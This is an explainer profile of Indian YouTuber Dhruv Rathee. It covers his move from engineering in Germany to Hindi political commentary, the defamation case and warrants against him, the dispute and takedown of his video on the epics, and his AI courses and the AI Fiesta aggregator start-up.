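# Dhruv Rathee: from engineering student in Germany to Hindi-language political YouTuber

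## How did an engineering student in Germany become a political YouTuber?

Dhruv Rathee is an Indian YouTuber who makes explainer videos in Hindi. Many are about politics, and he became known for criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which has led India's national government since 2014. On 23 October 2026, his main channel had 33.2 million subscribers, and all his channels together had 42.3 million. He lives in Germany, where he trained as an engineer. When police near Delhi detained him on the day of a protest that month, Hindustan Times' *Who is Dhruv Rathee?* (2026) described his career as going "from travel videos to political commentary".

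In 2025, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism profiled him among the Indian news creators with significant reach. They noted that their sample leaned towards educated, English-speaking people in cities. He says he set out to reach a different audience.

### Rohtak, Delhi, Karlsruhe

Rathee comes from a middle-class family in Rohtak, a city in the northern state of Haryana, according to Lokmat Times' *Who Is Dhruv Rathee?* (2024), which draws on an autobiographical video he released in 2023. The Swaddle's profile *The People's YouTuber* (2024) reports that he had his early schooling in Haryana and later went to a school in Delhi that followed the national CBSE curriculum. He started making videos as a child, well before he took up engineering or politics. In *Media space 'rapidly shrinking' in India* (2019), an interview with the German broadcaster DW, he recalled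 animating clay toys at nine or ten. In the 2023 video, he dated his first webcam recording to 2003, when he was eight or nine.

Rathee moved to Germany at 17 and earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and then a master's in renewable energy at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The Wire, an Indian news site, covered his training there in a 2024 interview.

Rathee has explained why he stayed in Germany more fully than why he went. In *Dhruv Rathee Exposes BJP IT Cell, Propaganda Films, Godi Media*, a video interview by Learn By KK Create, he said that he started his YouTube channel after moving to Germany, during his bachelor's studies, and that his decision to stay afterwards also depended on his partner's wishes. He said that living away from India helps him because he feels less daily pressure and less famous, but that he understands some Indian problems less well than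 people who live with them. He gave the example of air pollution, which his team in India experiences directly and he reads about. His explainer video *India vs Germany* compares the two countries' education systems from the fourth class through high school and university to the first job, then discusses what India could change.

When Rathee explains why he did not become an engineer, he talks about his interests and does not mention the job market. His website gives engineering as his background but economics and political science as his passion, and he writes there that he studied those for a second bachelor's degree (he does not say that he finished it). He told DW that he had wanted to do something "more meaningful and with more passion". The timing must have helped, because at 24, when most engineers are looking for a first or second job, he had both engineering degrees and more than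 1.7 million subscribers.

### When the channel began

Published dates for when Rathee started making videos range from 2013 to 2016. In February 2019, the Indian news site Scroll.in wrote that he began a video blog in 2013 to document his travels, and Lokmat Times gives the same year. *Fact-Checking Indian Media Is Tough. Dhruv Rathee Uses Youtube to Do It*, an October 2023 profile in Time, dates his discovery of YouTube to 2014. Devarsi Ghosh's May 2018 profile for Scroll.in puts his first upload four years earlier, which also means 2014. His website lists the main channel as "active since" 2016.

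Rathee's first video supports a 2014 start better than a 2013 one. The Swaddle identifies it as "Crazy German Water Park: Filmed on iPhone 5s", a clip without dialogue or script in which he goes down slides and does somersaults in a pool, and says he was 19 when he uploaded it. He turned 19 on 8 October 2013, so he could have uploaded it that year only in the last twelve weeks. That is an unusual time of year for a water park visit, though Germany has indoor ones.

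Rathee cannot have uploaded his first video in 2016, because he had published a political video by October 2014. The most likely explanation for the 2016 date is that his website counts from the year he began posting political videos regularly.

### The India he was watching

In 2011, when the Congress party led India's government, an activist named Anna Hazare, who modelled himself on Gandhi, was leading hunger strikes and marches against corruption. The protesters wanted a Lokpal, a national ombudsman with power to investigate politicians and officials. Rathee, who was finishing school in Delhi, followed the campaign closely in the media but never joined the protests. He told Scroll.in that he had board exams to prepare for, and told Learn By KK Create that his parents were very much against his taking part.

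The Swaddle writes that the movement gave well-off city people a voice against Congress and so indirectly helped the BJP win its absolute majority in the 2014 general election. Arvind Kejriwal, one of the movement's leaders, entered politics with the new Aam Aadmi Party ("common man's party", AAP) and became chief minister of Delhi. Rathee at first sympathized with both parties. "I had a lot of hopes from Modi when he became Prime Minister," he told the magazine.

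Several young Indians who started political channels in these years told Scroll.in that most television news channels were broadcasting government propaganda. One of them, a law student called Wali Rahmani, asked why every channel in 2018 was criticising Jawaharlal Nehru, a prime minister who died in 1964, while praising Modi. Rathee pointed to an undercover investigation by the website Cobrapost, which he said showed that news channels take money to produce propaganda, and he complained that most outlets had ignored it. Pamela Philipose, a journalist and media researcher, told The Swaddle that Modi had learned to reach people directly through digital media and had tamed the mainstream press partly through ties with its owners.

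Some of these witnesses compete with television for viewers, and none of them provides data on how widely the public shared their distrust. But there was an audience for news outside television. New Lines Magazine reported that when Ravish Kumar, a star Hindi anchor and government critic, later resigned from the channel NDTV, his YouTube video explaining why drew more than 9 million views. From about 2014, cheap smartphones and mobile data were also bringing very large numbers of Indians online for the first time.

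### The first political video, step by step

In October 2014, five months after the election, Rathee followed his clips of rollercoasters and forest treks with a music video called *BJP Exposed: Lies Behind The Bullshit*. Ghosh describes how the video worked in a profile for Scroll.in.

Rathee claimed in the video's title that the BJP had lied to voters. He set clips of Modi's speeches from before the election against the government's failures and reversals after it, and concluded from the mismatch that what Modi had said was false. Rathee said he was angry enough to make the video because Modi, who had campaigned against corruption, had since allied himself with a politician accused of it and had shown no interest in the Lokpal law. He also cited a vice president of the party's Delhi unit who had been caught on camera offering a bribe.

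The contrast between two clips cannot show that a broken promise was a lie, because it cannot show that the speaker never meant to keep it. Five months is also a short time to judge a government on a law, and a bribe offered by a party official in Delhi is stronger evidence about that official than about the prime minister. The method can still hold a politician to his own recorded words, which viewers can check. The video drew more than 50,000 views, which was respectable for a student's travel channel but did not make Rathee well known.

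That began in 2016, with a different kind of video. Ajay Sehrawat, who later became a spokesperson for the BJP's youth wing, had posted a viral clip complaining about the inefficiency of Kejriwal's government in Delhi. Rathee made a video that used research to debunk Sehrawat's claims and concluded that viewers should not have shared the clip without checking it. The video brought Rathee serious attention online for the first time.

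Published accounts differ on his motives, and the two videos help to reconcile them. He told DW that he turned to politics because he was disappointed with the BJP in 2014. Time reports that he turned from travel to fact-checking because people "blindly trusted whatever they saw on YouTube or WhatsApp". These accounts can both be true if they describe different years. Disappointment with Modi explains the 2014 music video. The worry about credulous viewers matches what he told Scroll.in about 2016, that seeing people share Sehrawat's videos without checking them had convinced him that somebody needed to show them research. It is unclear how much political content he published between the two videos, which were more than a year apart.

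### A one-man newsroom

From late 2016 through 2017, Rathee made many videos about current news, including the government's sudden withdrawal of high-value banknotes, the army's "surgical strikes" after an attack on its base at Uri, the alleged hacking of voting machines, and the finance bill. In nearly all of them, he looked straight into the camera and examined a story or claim that was already circulating, using figures and published reports. He worked alone. In Newslaundry's *NL Interviews* (2019), he talked about asking experts to help him verify facts, and about the mistakes that still got through.

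Rathee uncovered little of the material himself. Akash Banerjee, a satirist who made videos with him, told Scroll.in that the work was "not rocket science" because Rathee was relaying information that was already out there. Banerjee criticized media houses with far more money for choosing not to do the same. The format is also limited by its reliance on other people's reporting, since the quality of each video depends on that reporting and on what is selected from it.

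In March 2018 Rathee interviewed Mahavir Prasad, whom he presented as a former member of the BJP's "IT cell", its online campaigning unit. Prasad alleged that the unit spread fake news and stirred up hatred. The interview passed a million views within about two months. Rathee's earlier videos had used news reports, while this one offered first-hand testimony, though from only one man. A BJP volunteer soon filed a police complaint against Rathee over his videos about the IT cell.

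Rathee chose Hindi because he believed that online propaganda mostly swayed Hindi speakers, while English speakers in the cities were "still immune". Pankaj Jain, who ran a site debunking hoaxes, praised the decision because cheap data and phones had by then reached remote parts of the country. Rathee's early videos may not have reached those places, however. Scroll.in found in 2019 that his mixture of Hindi and English had made him popular in urban India, while a similar YouTuber, Kumar Shyam, had found his audience in the Hindi-speaking heartland.

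### Pee News and ThePrint

Rathee also parodied television news in *Pee News*, a recurring segment on his channel whose title rhymes with that of Zee News, a Hindi channel. He played the anchor, Tihar Chaudhry, "UNESCO certified world's best journalist", who shares his first name with Delhi's best-known prison. In character, he mocked right-wing trolls, the BJP and the politics of Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism, as well as the kind of news programme that he thought worked for the party. His critics responded angrily in the comments. In a companion series, *The Dhruv Rathee Show*, he presented news unfavourable to the ruling party that, in his view, the mainstream media had passed over.

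Between 2017 and early 2020 he also wrote opinion columns for ThePrint, a Delhi news site that publishes mostly in English. By his own reasoning, its readers needed him least, but the columns put him among professional commentators as he was becoming a regular guest on television debates.

### Whose side was he on?

Rathee has always rejected the label "anti-BJP". When Scroll.in described him as fighting the right wing in the headline of its 2018 profile, he objected on Twitter and the site changed the headline. He told DW that he would have been as critical of any other government, and described himself as "one-third journalist, one-third activist and one-third YouTuber". In his autobiographical video, he called himself "100% anti-Congress".

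The early videos fit this only in part, because they defended Kejriwal's government in Delhi as well as criticising Modi. Opponents accused Rathee of being an agent of the AAP. He attributed his sympathy for Kejriwal's government to his political start in the Hazare movement, and said he had been angered by Modi's alleged destruction of Kejriwal's anti-corruption bureau. He denied working for any party, saying the opposition probably thought he did its work for free and so had no reason to pay him. By May 2018 he had interviewed an AAP minister and a Congress politician but nobody from the right, where he said nobody would agree to an interview. Kejriwal later faced a defamation case for retweeting one of Rathee's 2018 videos, ThePrint reported.

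In these years, then, he scrutinised one government much harder than another, and viewers who took the channel for a neutral fact-checking service would have missed that. None of this is evidence that a party paid or directed him.

In 2017 and 2018, a group of mostly pro-BJP channels appeared, and Scroll.in thought many had started as a reaction to Rathee's popularity. One, Aaj Ki Taza Khabar, had made 19 videos claiming to expose his lies, and another called him a serial liar in a title. In February 2019, four of these channels had about 640,000 subscribers combined, while Rathee had more than 1.4 million, up from 460,000 the previous May. He explained the gap by saying that people who wanted right-wing views could get them, better produced, on television every night.

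By the 2019 election, established broadcasters were hiring him. Rathee lists an election-analysis series for NDTV that year and films for BBC Hindi. For the films, he went to Bihar to ask voters about caste and to Varanasi, Modi's constituency, to see how much had changed in five years.

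## How did his channel grow, and what followed from its political reach?

In 2019, when broadcasters were starting to hire Rathee, his own channel had about 1.7 million subscribers. It had passed 20 million by June 2024, and by 23 October 2026 it had reached 33.2 million, with 6.42 billion views. Between early 2019 and June 2024, he gained about 300,000 subscribers a month on average. But he said he gained five million in two months, more than eight times that rate, around the 2024 general election for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. Since then he has averaged under half a million a month, which is still faster than before the election.

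He also started smaller channels, including one for travel in July 2020 and, by February 2022, one for 30-second fact videos. These side channels, several of them in other Indian languages, account for about 9 million of his 42.3 million subscriptions. That total counts viewers once for each channel they follow, so he has fewer than 42.3 million individual subscribers.

Time put him on its Next Generation Leaders list in October 2023, months before the election surge. The magazine's editors choose the list, so his inclusion reflects their judgement of his fact-checking rather than the size of his audience. It also shows that he had a reputation abroad before his most famous video.

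### The dictatorship video

In February 2024, about two months before voting began, Rathee published an explainer video asking whether India was becoming a dictatorship. One of his main examples was the January election for mayor of Chandigarh, a city north of Delhi. Cameras had recorded the presiding officer defacing ballots cast for the opposition's candidate, which made them invalid. The Supreme Court overturned the result and declared that candidate the winner. Rathee also cited the government's handling of farmers' protests and investigating agencies' pressure on opposition politicians, and argued that India was heading towards one-party rule.

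Chandigarh was a good example because the Supreme Court had confirmed the facts. But it also weakens his conclusion, since the court corrected the result within weeks. In June the BJP lost its majority, falling from 303 seats to 240 out of 543, and Modi needed coalition partners to stay in office. That is hard to reconcile with a finished dictatorship. But Rathee had asked where the country was heading, and a government can lose seats even in an election it has tilted in its favour.

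The dictatorship video had drawn more than 20 million views by the end of the election, about 400 times as many as his first political video in 2014. His other election videos drew millions, Hindustan Times reported. About 642 million people voted, so even if every view had come from a different Indian voter, the dictatorship video would have reached roughly 3% of them directly. Some views must have come from people watching twice or living abroad, but the count excludes anyone who saw a copy on WhatsApp.

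In April 2024, shortly before voting began, he announced channels with his videos dubbed into Tamil, Telugu, Bengali, Marathi and Kannada. In the 2011 census, Hindi was the first language of only about 44% of Indians, and these five languages covered about another 31%. The timing suggests that he wanted to reach these speakers before they voted, though Tamil Nadu, where most Tamil speakers live, voted on the first day.

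### Did he change votes?

Nobody has shown that Rathee's videos changed votes. The evidence from 2024 mostly shows how widely they circulated, through view counts, forwarded clips, and stories of people gathering to watch them on large screens. The Reuters Institute's profile of him is better evidence than anecdotes, but it is also about reach. To measure an effect on votes, a survey would have to compare viewers with similar non-viewers, and preferably ask both groups how they meant to vote before the videos came out. Otherwise, a finding that his viewers voted against the BJP might only mean that people who already disliked the party watched him.

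It is also hard to judge Rathee's influence from the national result. The BJP lost 63 seats, but its share of the vote fell by less than one percentage point. Local alliances, candidates, caste and prices could each explain a shift of that size. Rathee could plausibly have influenced some close contests and what people argued about during the campaign.

### Leading among whom?

Rathee leads among individuals who explain politics in Hindi on YouTube. The obvious comparison is Ravish Kumar, the former NDTV anchor, whose channel had a little over 10 million subscribers in 2025. Rathee is far from the biggest name on Hindi YouTube as a whole, where the music label T-Series had roughly 300 million subscribers that year, the television news channel Aaj Tak around 70 million, and the comedian CarryMinati about 45 million.

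Even that comparison is loose, because Kumar is a reporter and broadcaster by trade, while Rathee also covers history, science and travel, and some of his subscribers presumably came for those. The safest claim is that Rathee has the largest following of any individual known mainly for Hindi political explainers, though that does not make him the most trusted or the most accurate.

### The case against him

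His critics argue, reasonably, that he examines the BJP much more closely than its opponents, picks examples that suit his conclusion, and presents the result as fact-checking. A video can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is accurate, and a viewer who trusts the presenter will not look for what was left out. Critics also say that he lectures Indians from Germany, where he does not have to live with the results. He has conceded part of this last point.

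Rathee withdrew a video on Sikh history after objections, and a dispute over an altered image followed in October 2026.

The most consequential factual dispute was over a video of 21 March 2026, "Can Hindus Eat BEEF? | Kerala Story 2 EXPOSED". According to The Week (2026), Rathee discussed diet in the Vedic period, the era of the oldest Hindu scriptures, and argued that two Sanskrit epics, the Mahabharata and the Valmiki Ramayana, mention deities such as Ram and Krishna consuming meat and alcohol. He also said that the Pandavas, the heroes of the Mahabharata, ate deer during their forest exile. Amita Sachdeva, a Supreme Court lawyer, called the statements about the deities false and accused him of deliberately distorting scripture.

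In the video, Rathee answers the charge of invention by citing the texts. The dispute then becomes one about what the verses mean, which people have long debated. In one often-quoted passage of the Ramayana, the monkey god Hanuman tells the captive Sita that Ram, in his grief, takes neither meat nor *madhu*, a word for honey or liquor. Some readers infer that he took both in happier times, while others read the passage as describing a man who abstains. A presenter can defend the first reading but should also tell viewers about the second.

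Rathee has always denied working for a party, and did so again in October 2026. He also showed his passport in answer to rumours about his nationality and said he would always remain an Indian citizen. Neither reply addresses the charge that he uses evidence selectively, which does not depend on whether anyone pays him or on his citizenship.

### A bribery claim from 2018

The oldest legal dispute grew out of Rathee's March 2018 interview with Mahavir Prasad about the BJP's IT cell. In May 2018 Rathee published a follow-up, "BJP IT Cell Part II", alleging that Vikas Pandey, whom he described as a senior figure in the unit, had offered Prasad 50 lakh rupees (5 million) to defame Rathee. Jha gives this account in *Delhi court issues fresh non-bailable warrant against Dhruv Rathee; complainant seeks LOC*. Open Magazine's *Delhi Court Issues Fresh Non-Bailable Warrant Against YouTuber Dhruv Rathee*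 says instead that the IT cell tried to bribe Pandey. Jha's version is more likely to be right because it explains why Pandey complained.

Pandey, also known as Vikas Sankrityayan, says the allegation is false and damaging. He began criminal defamation proceedings against Rathee and against Arvind Kejriwal, who had retweeted the video. Prasad is also accused in the case. Criminal defamation in India is punishable by up to two years in prison. Kejriwal told the Supreme Court in February 2024 that retweeting the video had been a mistake, but this did not establish whether anyone had offered a bribe.

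The court first summoned Rathee in July 2019. Open Magazine reported that its staff repeatedly failed to deliver the summons over the following years. Pandey's side said this was because Rathee lived mostly abroad. So the case had hardly moved when Rathee came to India in October 2026.

### How YouTube came to withhold the epics video

Sachdeva complained to Google, which owns YouTube, about the March 2026 video. She then appealed to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which the Indian government set up to hear appeals against platforms' content decisions. When the committee did not decide, she asked the Delhi High Court to make it act. Separately, she filed a criminal complaint before a magistrate, who asked the police what action they had taken. By late September the police had told the court that they were investigating and had asked Google for details.

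On 3 July Justice Swarana Kanta Sharma gave the committee 15 days to decide. She did not rule on whether Rathee's statements were true or lawful. At the same hearing the government's lawyer, Chetan Sharma, argued that the video was harmful and divisive and that Google should have taken it down, according to Prokerala's *Delhi HC asks GAC to decide plea against Dhruv Rathee's YouTube video* (2026). Google's lawyer said the company would obey a court order.

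The order to remove the video, which Sachdeva dates to 15 July, came from the government's side. The government had told a court what it thought of the video, and less than two weeks later one of its own committees decided the appeal. The committee may have had good reasons, but the arrangement is uncomfortable because the committee was not independent.

On 11 August Google told the High Court that it had withheld the video in India. The legal news site Bar and Bench reported the argument that followed. Sachdeva pointed out that people could still watch the video abroad, or in India through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and asked for its removal worldwide. Google replied that a larger bench of the same court was already considering whether Indian orders could apply worldwide. Sachdeva also wanted action against copies that other YouTubers had uploaded. Google said this needed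 a separate case, while the government's lawyer said the order should cover every copy, or the process would be "an endless exercise".

Copies of the video became the next dispute. In webindia123's *Defamation suit against Dhruv Rathee* (2026), Sachdeva said that "someone" had cut a three-minute segment from the 21-minute video and uploaded it again. The High Court then allowed her to start fresh proceedings, and in October she filed a civil suit against Rathee at Delhi's Saket court. She asked for damages for defamation, a declaration and an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something). A faulty video link cut short her lawyer's argument, and the judge adjourned the case to 5 November. In her statement she did not accuse Rathee of uploading the segment himself. She also said that the High Court had directed the government to have the original video removed, but the court's order of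 3 July only required a decision and left the outcome to the committee.

Removal demands like this are common in India. Google received 4,006 of them from Indian courts and government agencies in the first half of 2026, up 61% on the previous six months, according to Prokerala's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). YouTube was the target of 3,399, and defamation was the most common ground. The requests covered 65,091 items, and Google removed about a third of them. Rathee's fame probably helped to draw the complaint, but it cannot fully explain what happened to his video.

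### October 2026: from the screen to the street

Rathee had followed the anti-corruption marches of 2011 from home. On 8 October 2026, his 32nd birthday, he joined a protest in person for the first time, at Freedom Park in Bengaluru. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), the protest movement that organised it, was demanding the resignation of India's Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, and opposed the Special Intensive Revision, a large-scale check of the electoral rolls. Rathee's return to India had already drawn 6.4 million likes and 125,000 comments.

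In Newslaundry's *Dhruv Rathee interview* (2026), Rathee said he had supported the movement since before its earlier protests against the education minister. He backed three demands: Kumar's resignation, a neutral successor, and a reversal of the changes to the rolls. India's opposition alliance was demanding much the same, and he welcomed its support, but he said the issue concerned BJP voters as well. "I'm not on anyone's payroll. I'm not here for a regime change," he said. He explained that he felt the need to say so because he had arrived as Elon Musk was publicly attacking Indian "oligarchs", accusing them of obstructing his satellite internet service, and people online were connecting the two.

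He also said that all the police officers he had met supported the cause, and that if things "really fall apart" he hoped most would stand by the country rather than their jobs. He was now taking part in the movement, not just explaining an electoral dispute, which makes it harder to see his videos on the subject as the work of an outside fact-checker.

The CJP had called a march in Delhi for 10 October. Police declared the protest illegal, and that day they detained Rathee at a house in Gurugram, next to Delhi, where he was staying. They released him the next day. No court had convicted him of anything. He then met Kapil Sibal, an MP and senior lawyer, and held what he called his first press conference. Afterwards he joked that he now led Modi one-nil, a dig at how rarely the prime minister takes questions from the press.

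### The warrants

The 2018 defamation case became active again the day after his release. On 12 October the court agreed to an early hearing and allowed Pandey's side to have the summons delivered by hand. It also let the complainant accompany the official delivering it. The official found the Gurugram house locked.

On 17 October the court issued bailable warrants, which allow police to arrest a person but entitle that person to release on bail (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi Court Issues Bailable Warrants Against YouTuber Dhruv Rathee*). Police could not carry them out. The magistrate, Rahul Jain, issued new ones on 31 October, when Pandey's lawyer told him that Rathee had already left the country (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Delhi court issues fresh bailable warrants against YouTuber Dhruv Rathee*).

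On 23 November another magistrate, Anam Rais Khan, issued a non-bailable warrant, under which the court decides whether an arrested person gets bail. Press accounts differ on how many non-bailable warrants there had been. Sen (2026) is headlined *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee faces third non-bailable warrant in 2018 defamation case*, but the article lists two earlier rounds of bailable warrants. Jha calls the November warrant the first non-bailable one, which fits the dates in Sen's article.

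At the next hearing, on 3 December, the court learned that police had been unable to execute that warrant either, and that Rathee had left India in October. Khan issued a fresh non-bailable warrant and addressed it to a more senior police officer. Pandey's lawyer, Samaksh Sharma, asked the court to obtain Rathee's passport details from the foreign ministry so that the authorities could issue a look-out circular, an alert to immigration officers at airports and borders. Prasad's lawyer objected. Because Khan was only standing in for Jain, who was on leave, she left the request for him to decide.

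The next hearing is on 4 January 2027. All these orders concern Rathee's appearance in court. More than eight years after the video, the court has not decided whether his bribery allegation was defamatory.

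## What businesses has he built, and how do his AI products work?

Rathee's political work brought him his largest audience and his legal troubles. Since 2020 he has also presented travel films, hosted a podcast, sold courses and co-founded an AI company.

His travel channel had about 3.37 million subscribers when his main channel had 29.6 million, according to Rathee's website. He also presents travel films for DW, including *Big city vibe* (2023), a 26-minute episode of *Check-in* in which he tours Berlin, Munich and Cologne. In 2020 he made *Decode with Dhruv*, a series about well-known films and shows, for Netflix India. *Netflix India Streams Death Note YouTube Video Featuring Dhruv Rathee* (Hazra, 2020) describes a November 2020 video in which he gave a short history of anime in India and then analysed the Japanese series *Death Note*.

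His Spotify podcast, *Maha Bharat with Dhruv Rathee*, is closer to the explainer videos. In it he explains how to file a police case, what a republic is and what India's central bank does. Companies also pay him to promote their products. On his website he says he won't advertise alcohol, tobacco, gambling or political parties, and promises sponsors a "fair gap" before he promotes a competitor.

### Teaching people to use ChatGPT

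Rathee sells his own courses through Dhruv Rathee Academy, which moved into AI early. *Master ChatGPT* (2023), the academy's page for a one-hour student edition, offered a bonus to anyone who bought before 12 June 2023, so the course was probably on sale about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The student edition is a single chapter of the full course, for students who cannot afford the rest.

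Dhruv Rathee Academy's *Master ChatGPT* is a course of recorded videos in Hindi with English subtitles. Rathee first explains how chatbots work, including the training method in which people rate a model's answers, and then teaches how to write prompts. Separate chapters cover study, home life and business, with lessons on exam revision, diet plans and market research. In the sixth chapter, he spends 12 minutes on the limits and biases of language models and five and a half minutes on "Should We Be Scared of AI?"

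Those six chapters last a little over four hours. Rathee has since more than doubled the course's length by adding a recorded workshop from Dubai, lessons on images and voice, and, in July 2025, two hours on newer models and research tools. The academy advertises 10.5 hours, but the listed lessons add up to about nine. Some lessons are out of date. One compares ChatGPT with Bing AI and Google Bard, names that Microsoft and Google have since dropped.

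He also teaches live online. Dhruv Rathee Academy's *The AI Masterclass* (2025), a two-and-a-half-hour session in Hindi on 29 June 2025, sold out. The academy promised questions and answers and about 20 tools, including ChatGPT, the search service Perplexity and the image generator Midjourney. That leaves at most seven or eight minutes per tool, enough to demonstrate it but hardly enough for practice. AI Fiesta's *Learn 30+ AI Tools to* offered a session of the same length on 26 April 2026, covering more than 30 tools, for ₹999.

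The third Masterclass, on 2 August 2026, was longer and cheaper. ThePrint's *Dhruv Rathee has an AI course* (2026) lists it at three and a half hours and ₹499, marked down from ₹1,799. Rathee advertised it with a video in which he called out to a tiger named Sheru and then told viewers that AI had made it.

Rathee had another workshop that same evening, Dhruv Rathee Academy's *Making Apps & Games with AI* (2026). Beginners were to build a personal website with a chatbot, two games and a tool that summarises web pages in three and a half hours. They would use the programming language Python and Cursor, an editor in which AI helps write the code. The academy promised that Rathee would lead the opening and the questions, and named a graduate of the engineering institute IIT Bombay as a second teacher, who presumably handled much of the coding.

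The advertising for these workshops deserves some scepticism. AI Fiesta told buyers of the April session that AI could help them go from no followers to 100,000 in three months, which no workshop can ensure. The testimonials are a worse problem. In August 2026 AI Fiesta sold a similar workshop taught by Nivedan Rathi. On AI Fiesta's *The AI Masterclass* (2026), a customer called Hassan thanks Rathi in almost the same words he uses to thank Rathee on the academy's pages. Somebody changed the teacher's name, so the quotations are poor evidence about either man's teaching.

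### From office tool to start-up

Rathee announced AI Fiesta on YouTube on 17 August 2025. It is an AI aggregator, a service that sends a user's question to several companies' AI models and shows the answers in one place. His co-founders, Mohammad Hasan and Divyanshu Damani, had already founded TagMango, a company that helps online creators sell to their followers. TagMango was already handling payments for Rathee's academy when AI Fiesta launched.

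Soon after launching AI Fiesta, Rathee said in an interview that the idea came from his own team (Outlook Business, *Dhruv Rathee on His New Start-Up 'AI Fiesta'*). They preferred different chatbots for different jobs, such as ChatGPT for checking facts and Claude for writing, and the separate subscriptions cost more than $100 a month. He asked developers for a cheaper way, and the team used the result for a few months before he decided to sell it. According to IndianStartupNews' *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee launches first startup AI Fiesta* (2025), he said in the launch video that most people in India couldn't afford paid AI tools, which cost $20 to $30 a month each.

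The first plan covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek for ₹999 a month, or ₹834 a month for those who paid for a year. Subscribers could pay through UPI, India's instant bank-transfer system, which helped people without an international credit card.

### What happens to a prompt

An AI Fiesta subscriber types one question and chooses which models should answer it. The software sends the question to each model through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one company's program use another company's model for a fee. Each model answers separately, and the answers appear side by side. Subscribers can switch models on or off during a conversation without losing its history.

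On an early sales page, AI Fiesta's *World's Most Powerful AIs*, the company also offered "Super Fiesta", which picks one suitable model for each question, and a button that rewrites a rough prompt before sending it. The same page has a demonstration in which two of six models answered a question correctly, three gave incomplete answers and one was wrong. AI Fiesta presented this as a reason to compare models. But a subscriber who does not know the answer still has to work out which two to believe. (Rathee says that comparing models also reduces bias and error.)

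### The 400,000-token allowance

AI companies usually charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Each answer therefore adds to AI Fiesta's costs, while the subscriber's fee stays the same. The company limited those costs with a monthly allowance of 400,000 tokens, which it equated to about 300,000 words.

Kanchwala (2025), in *Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Unveils New AI Fiesta Startup*, reported a Reddit user's objection that all the models drew on this one allowance. Someone who uses 75,000 tokens a month with a single chatbot would use about 450,000 for the same questions if six models answered each one at about the same length, and the allowance would run out some three days before the end of the month. With two models switched on, the total would be 150,000.

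Rathee told Outlook Business that he set the limit by asking AI platforms how much an average person uses. Most answers were around 50,000 or 100,000 tokens a month, with heavy users at 200,000 to 250,000, so he chose 400,000 to leave some room. This method was weak because chatbots do not normally have access to their makers' usage records, and the estimates probably describe people who use one chatbot at a time. With six models answering every prompt, even his average user would need 300,000 to 600,000 tokens a month.

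He also said that fewer than 1% of early users had exceeded the limit, and that those who did received extra tokens free. The service was less than a month old, so nobody had yet used it for a full billing period. Some subscribers presumably switched models off, and many people pay for subscriptions they barely use. AI Fiesta later put average use at around 200,000 tokens a month, or about 33,000 per model for someone who always consults six. The allowance was tight for anyone who used the product as Rathee advertised it, but most customers apparently used it less.

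AI Fiesta later raised the allowance to 3 million tokens, but "premium" models use it up four times as fast. Someone who used only premium models would therefore get 750,000 tokens, still nearly twice the original limit. The person in the example could put every question to six premium models and use 1.8 million of the 3 million.

### Did it make $3 million in 36 hours?

AI Fiesta's founders announced that it had passed $3 million in *annual recurring revenue* within 36 hours, with more than 20,000 paying users. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income projected over a year, so the company had not collected $3 million in that time. If 20,000 people each paid ₹999 for a first month, it would have taken in about $235,000.

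The $3 million projection roughly fits the number of users. Twenty thousand people paying ₹999 a month would pay about ₹240 million in a year. Storyboard18's *Dhruv Rathee, TagMango founders launch AI Fiesta* (2025) equates ₹1,700 with $20, which makes that total $2.8 million. If they were all on the annual plan, the total would be less than $2.4 million. Reaching $3 million would take about 21,300 monthly subscribers or 25,500 annual ones, and either number would fit the description "more than 20,000".

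The prices included India's 18% goods and services tax, which companies collect for the government. Without the tax, 20,000 monthly subscribers would bring in $2.4 million a year, and AI Fiesta would have needed about 25,000 to reach $3 million. Rathee gave a lower count than the announcement, telling Outlook Business that the first wave was "10-20k customers". At the monthly price, that many customers would bring in between $1.4 million and $2.8 million a year, including tax.

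All the published figures come from the founders, although three publications printed them within three days. The Week's *India's Top YouTube Creator Dhruv Rathee Teams Up with YC-Backed TagMango Founders* (2025) is their press release, with a notice that the news agency distributing it took no editorial responsibility. Storyboard18 repeated the numbers the next day, and Kanchwala then credited them to "industry outlets". The figures also came too early to show whether customers would stay, because no monthly subscription had yet come up for renewal.

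### The critics, and what he answered

Some users on X dismissed AI Fiesta as a "college project", and critics called it a "wrapper", a thin layer around other companies' models. In *Why Dhruv Rathee's unremarkable AI platform may still succeed*, Sri wrote that it was not technically innovative and that its limits were not very generous, but that Rathee's influence and India's growing AI market could still make it succeed. Rathee largely accepted the criticism of the technology. "I never claimed that I have made some big innovation," he told Outlook Business, adding that the tool had solved a problem for him and might do so for others.

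That is a reasonable defence of the product, since convenience is worth paying for. But the founders claimed more than convenience in their press release. They called AI Fiesta "India's first AI super-app" and wrote that people already saw it as one of the country's most significant contributions to AI worldwide.

Other critics doubted that subscribers were getting the models they had paid for. StartupTalky's *AI Fiesta Hype* quotes an X user who accused Rathee of "scamming people". The user alleged that almost all the models, especially Gemini, ran on OpenAI's API, and that the service was not using the latest GPT-5. If the allegation about Gemini were true, customers who chose it would have received answers from OpenAI's models instead of Google's. AI Fiesta's billing records with each supplier could settle the matter. The company has since said that it uses the same API as the paid versions.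 This only partly answers the criticism, because AI companies sell models of several sizes through their APIs, and a direct subscription can include features that the API does not.

Reddit users also called the token limit a scam, and by 22 August Rathee had not replied. He later told Outlook Business that he left tokens out of the launch video because the team had not yet set a limit and wanted to see how much people used. Buyers could fairly complain that he advertised a subscription before deciding how much it would include, but that is much less serious than fraud, and the company did raise the limit.

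Price was the harder problem. Two days after the launch, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India at ₹399 a month. Rathee said OpenAI had done this "in response" to AI Fiesta, but he gave no evidence, and large companies rarely set a national price and payment system in two days. He argued that ₹999 for several chatbots was better value than ₹399 for one, and he promised a plan cheaper than ChatGPT's. The extra models were worth little to someone happy with a single chatbot. Google later matched the ₹399 price with its AI Plus plan, and Google's *Do more with AI for less* offered new subscribers six months at ₹199.

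### AI Fiesta in late 2026

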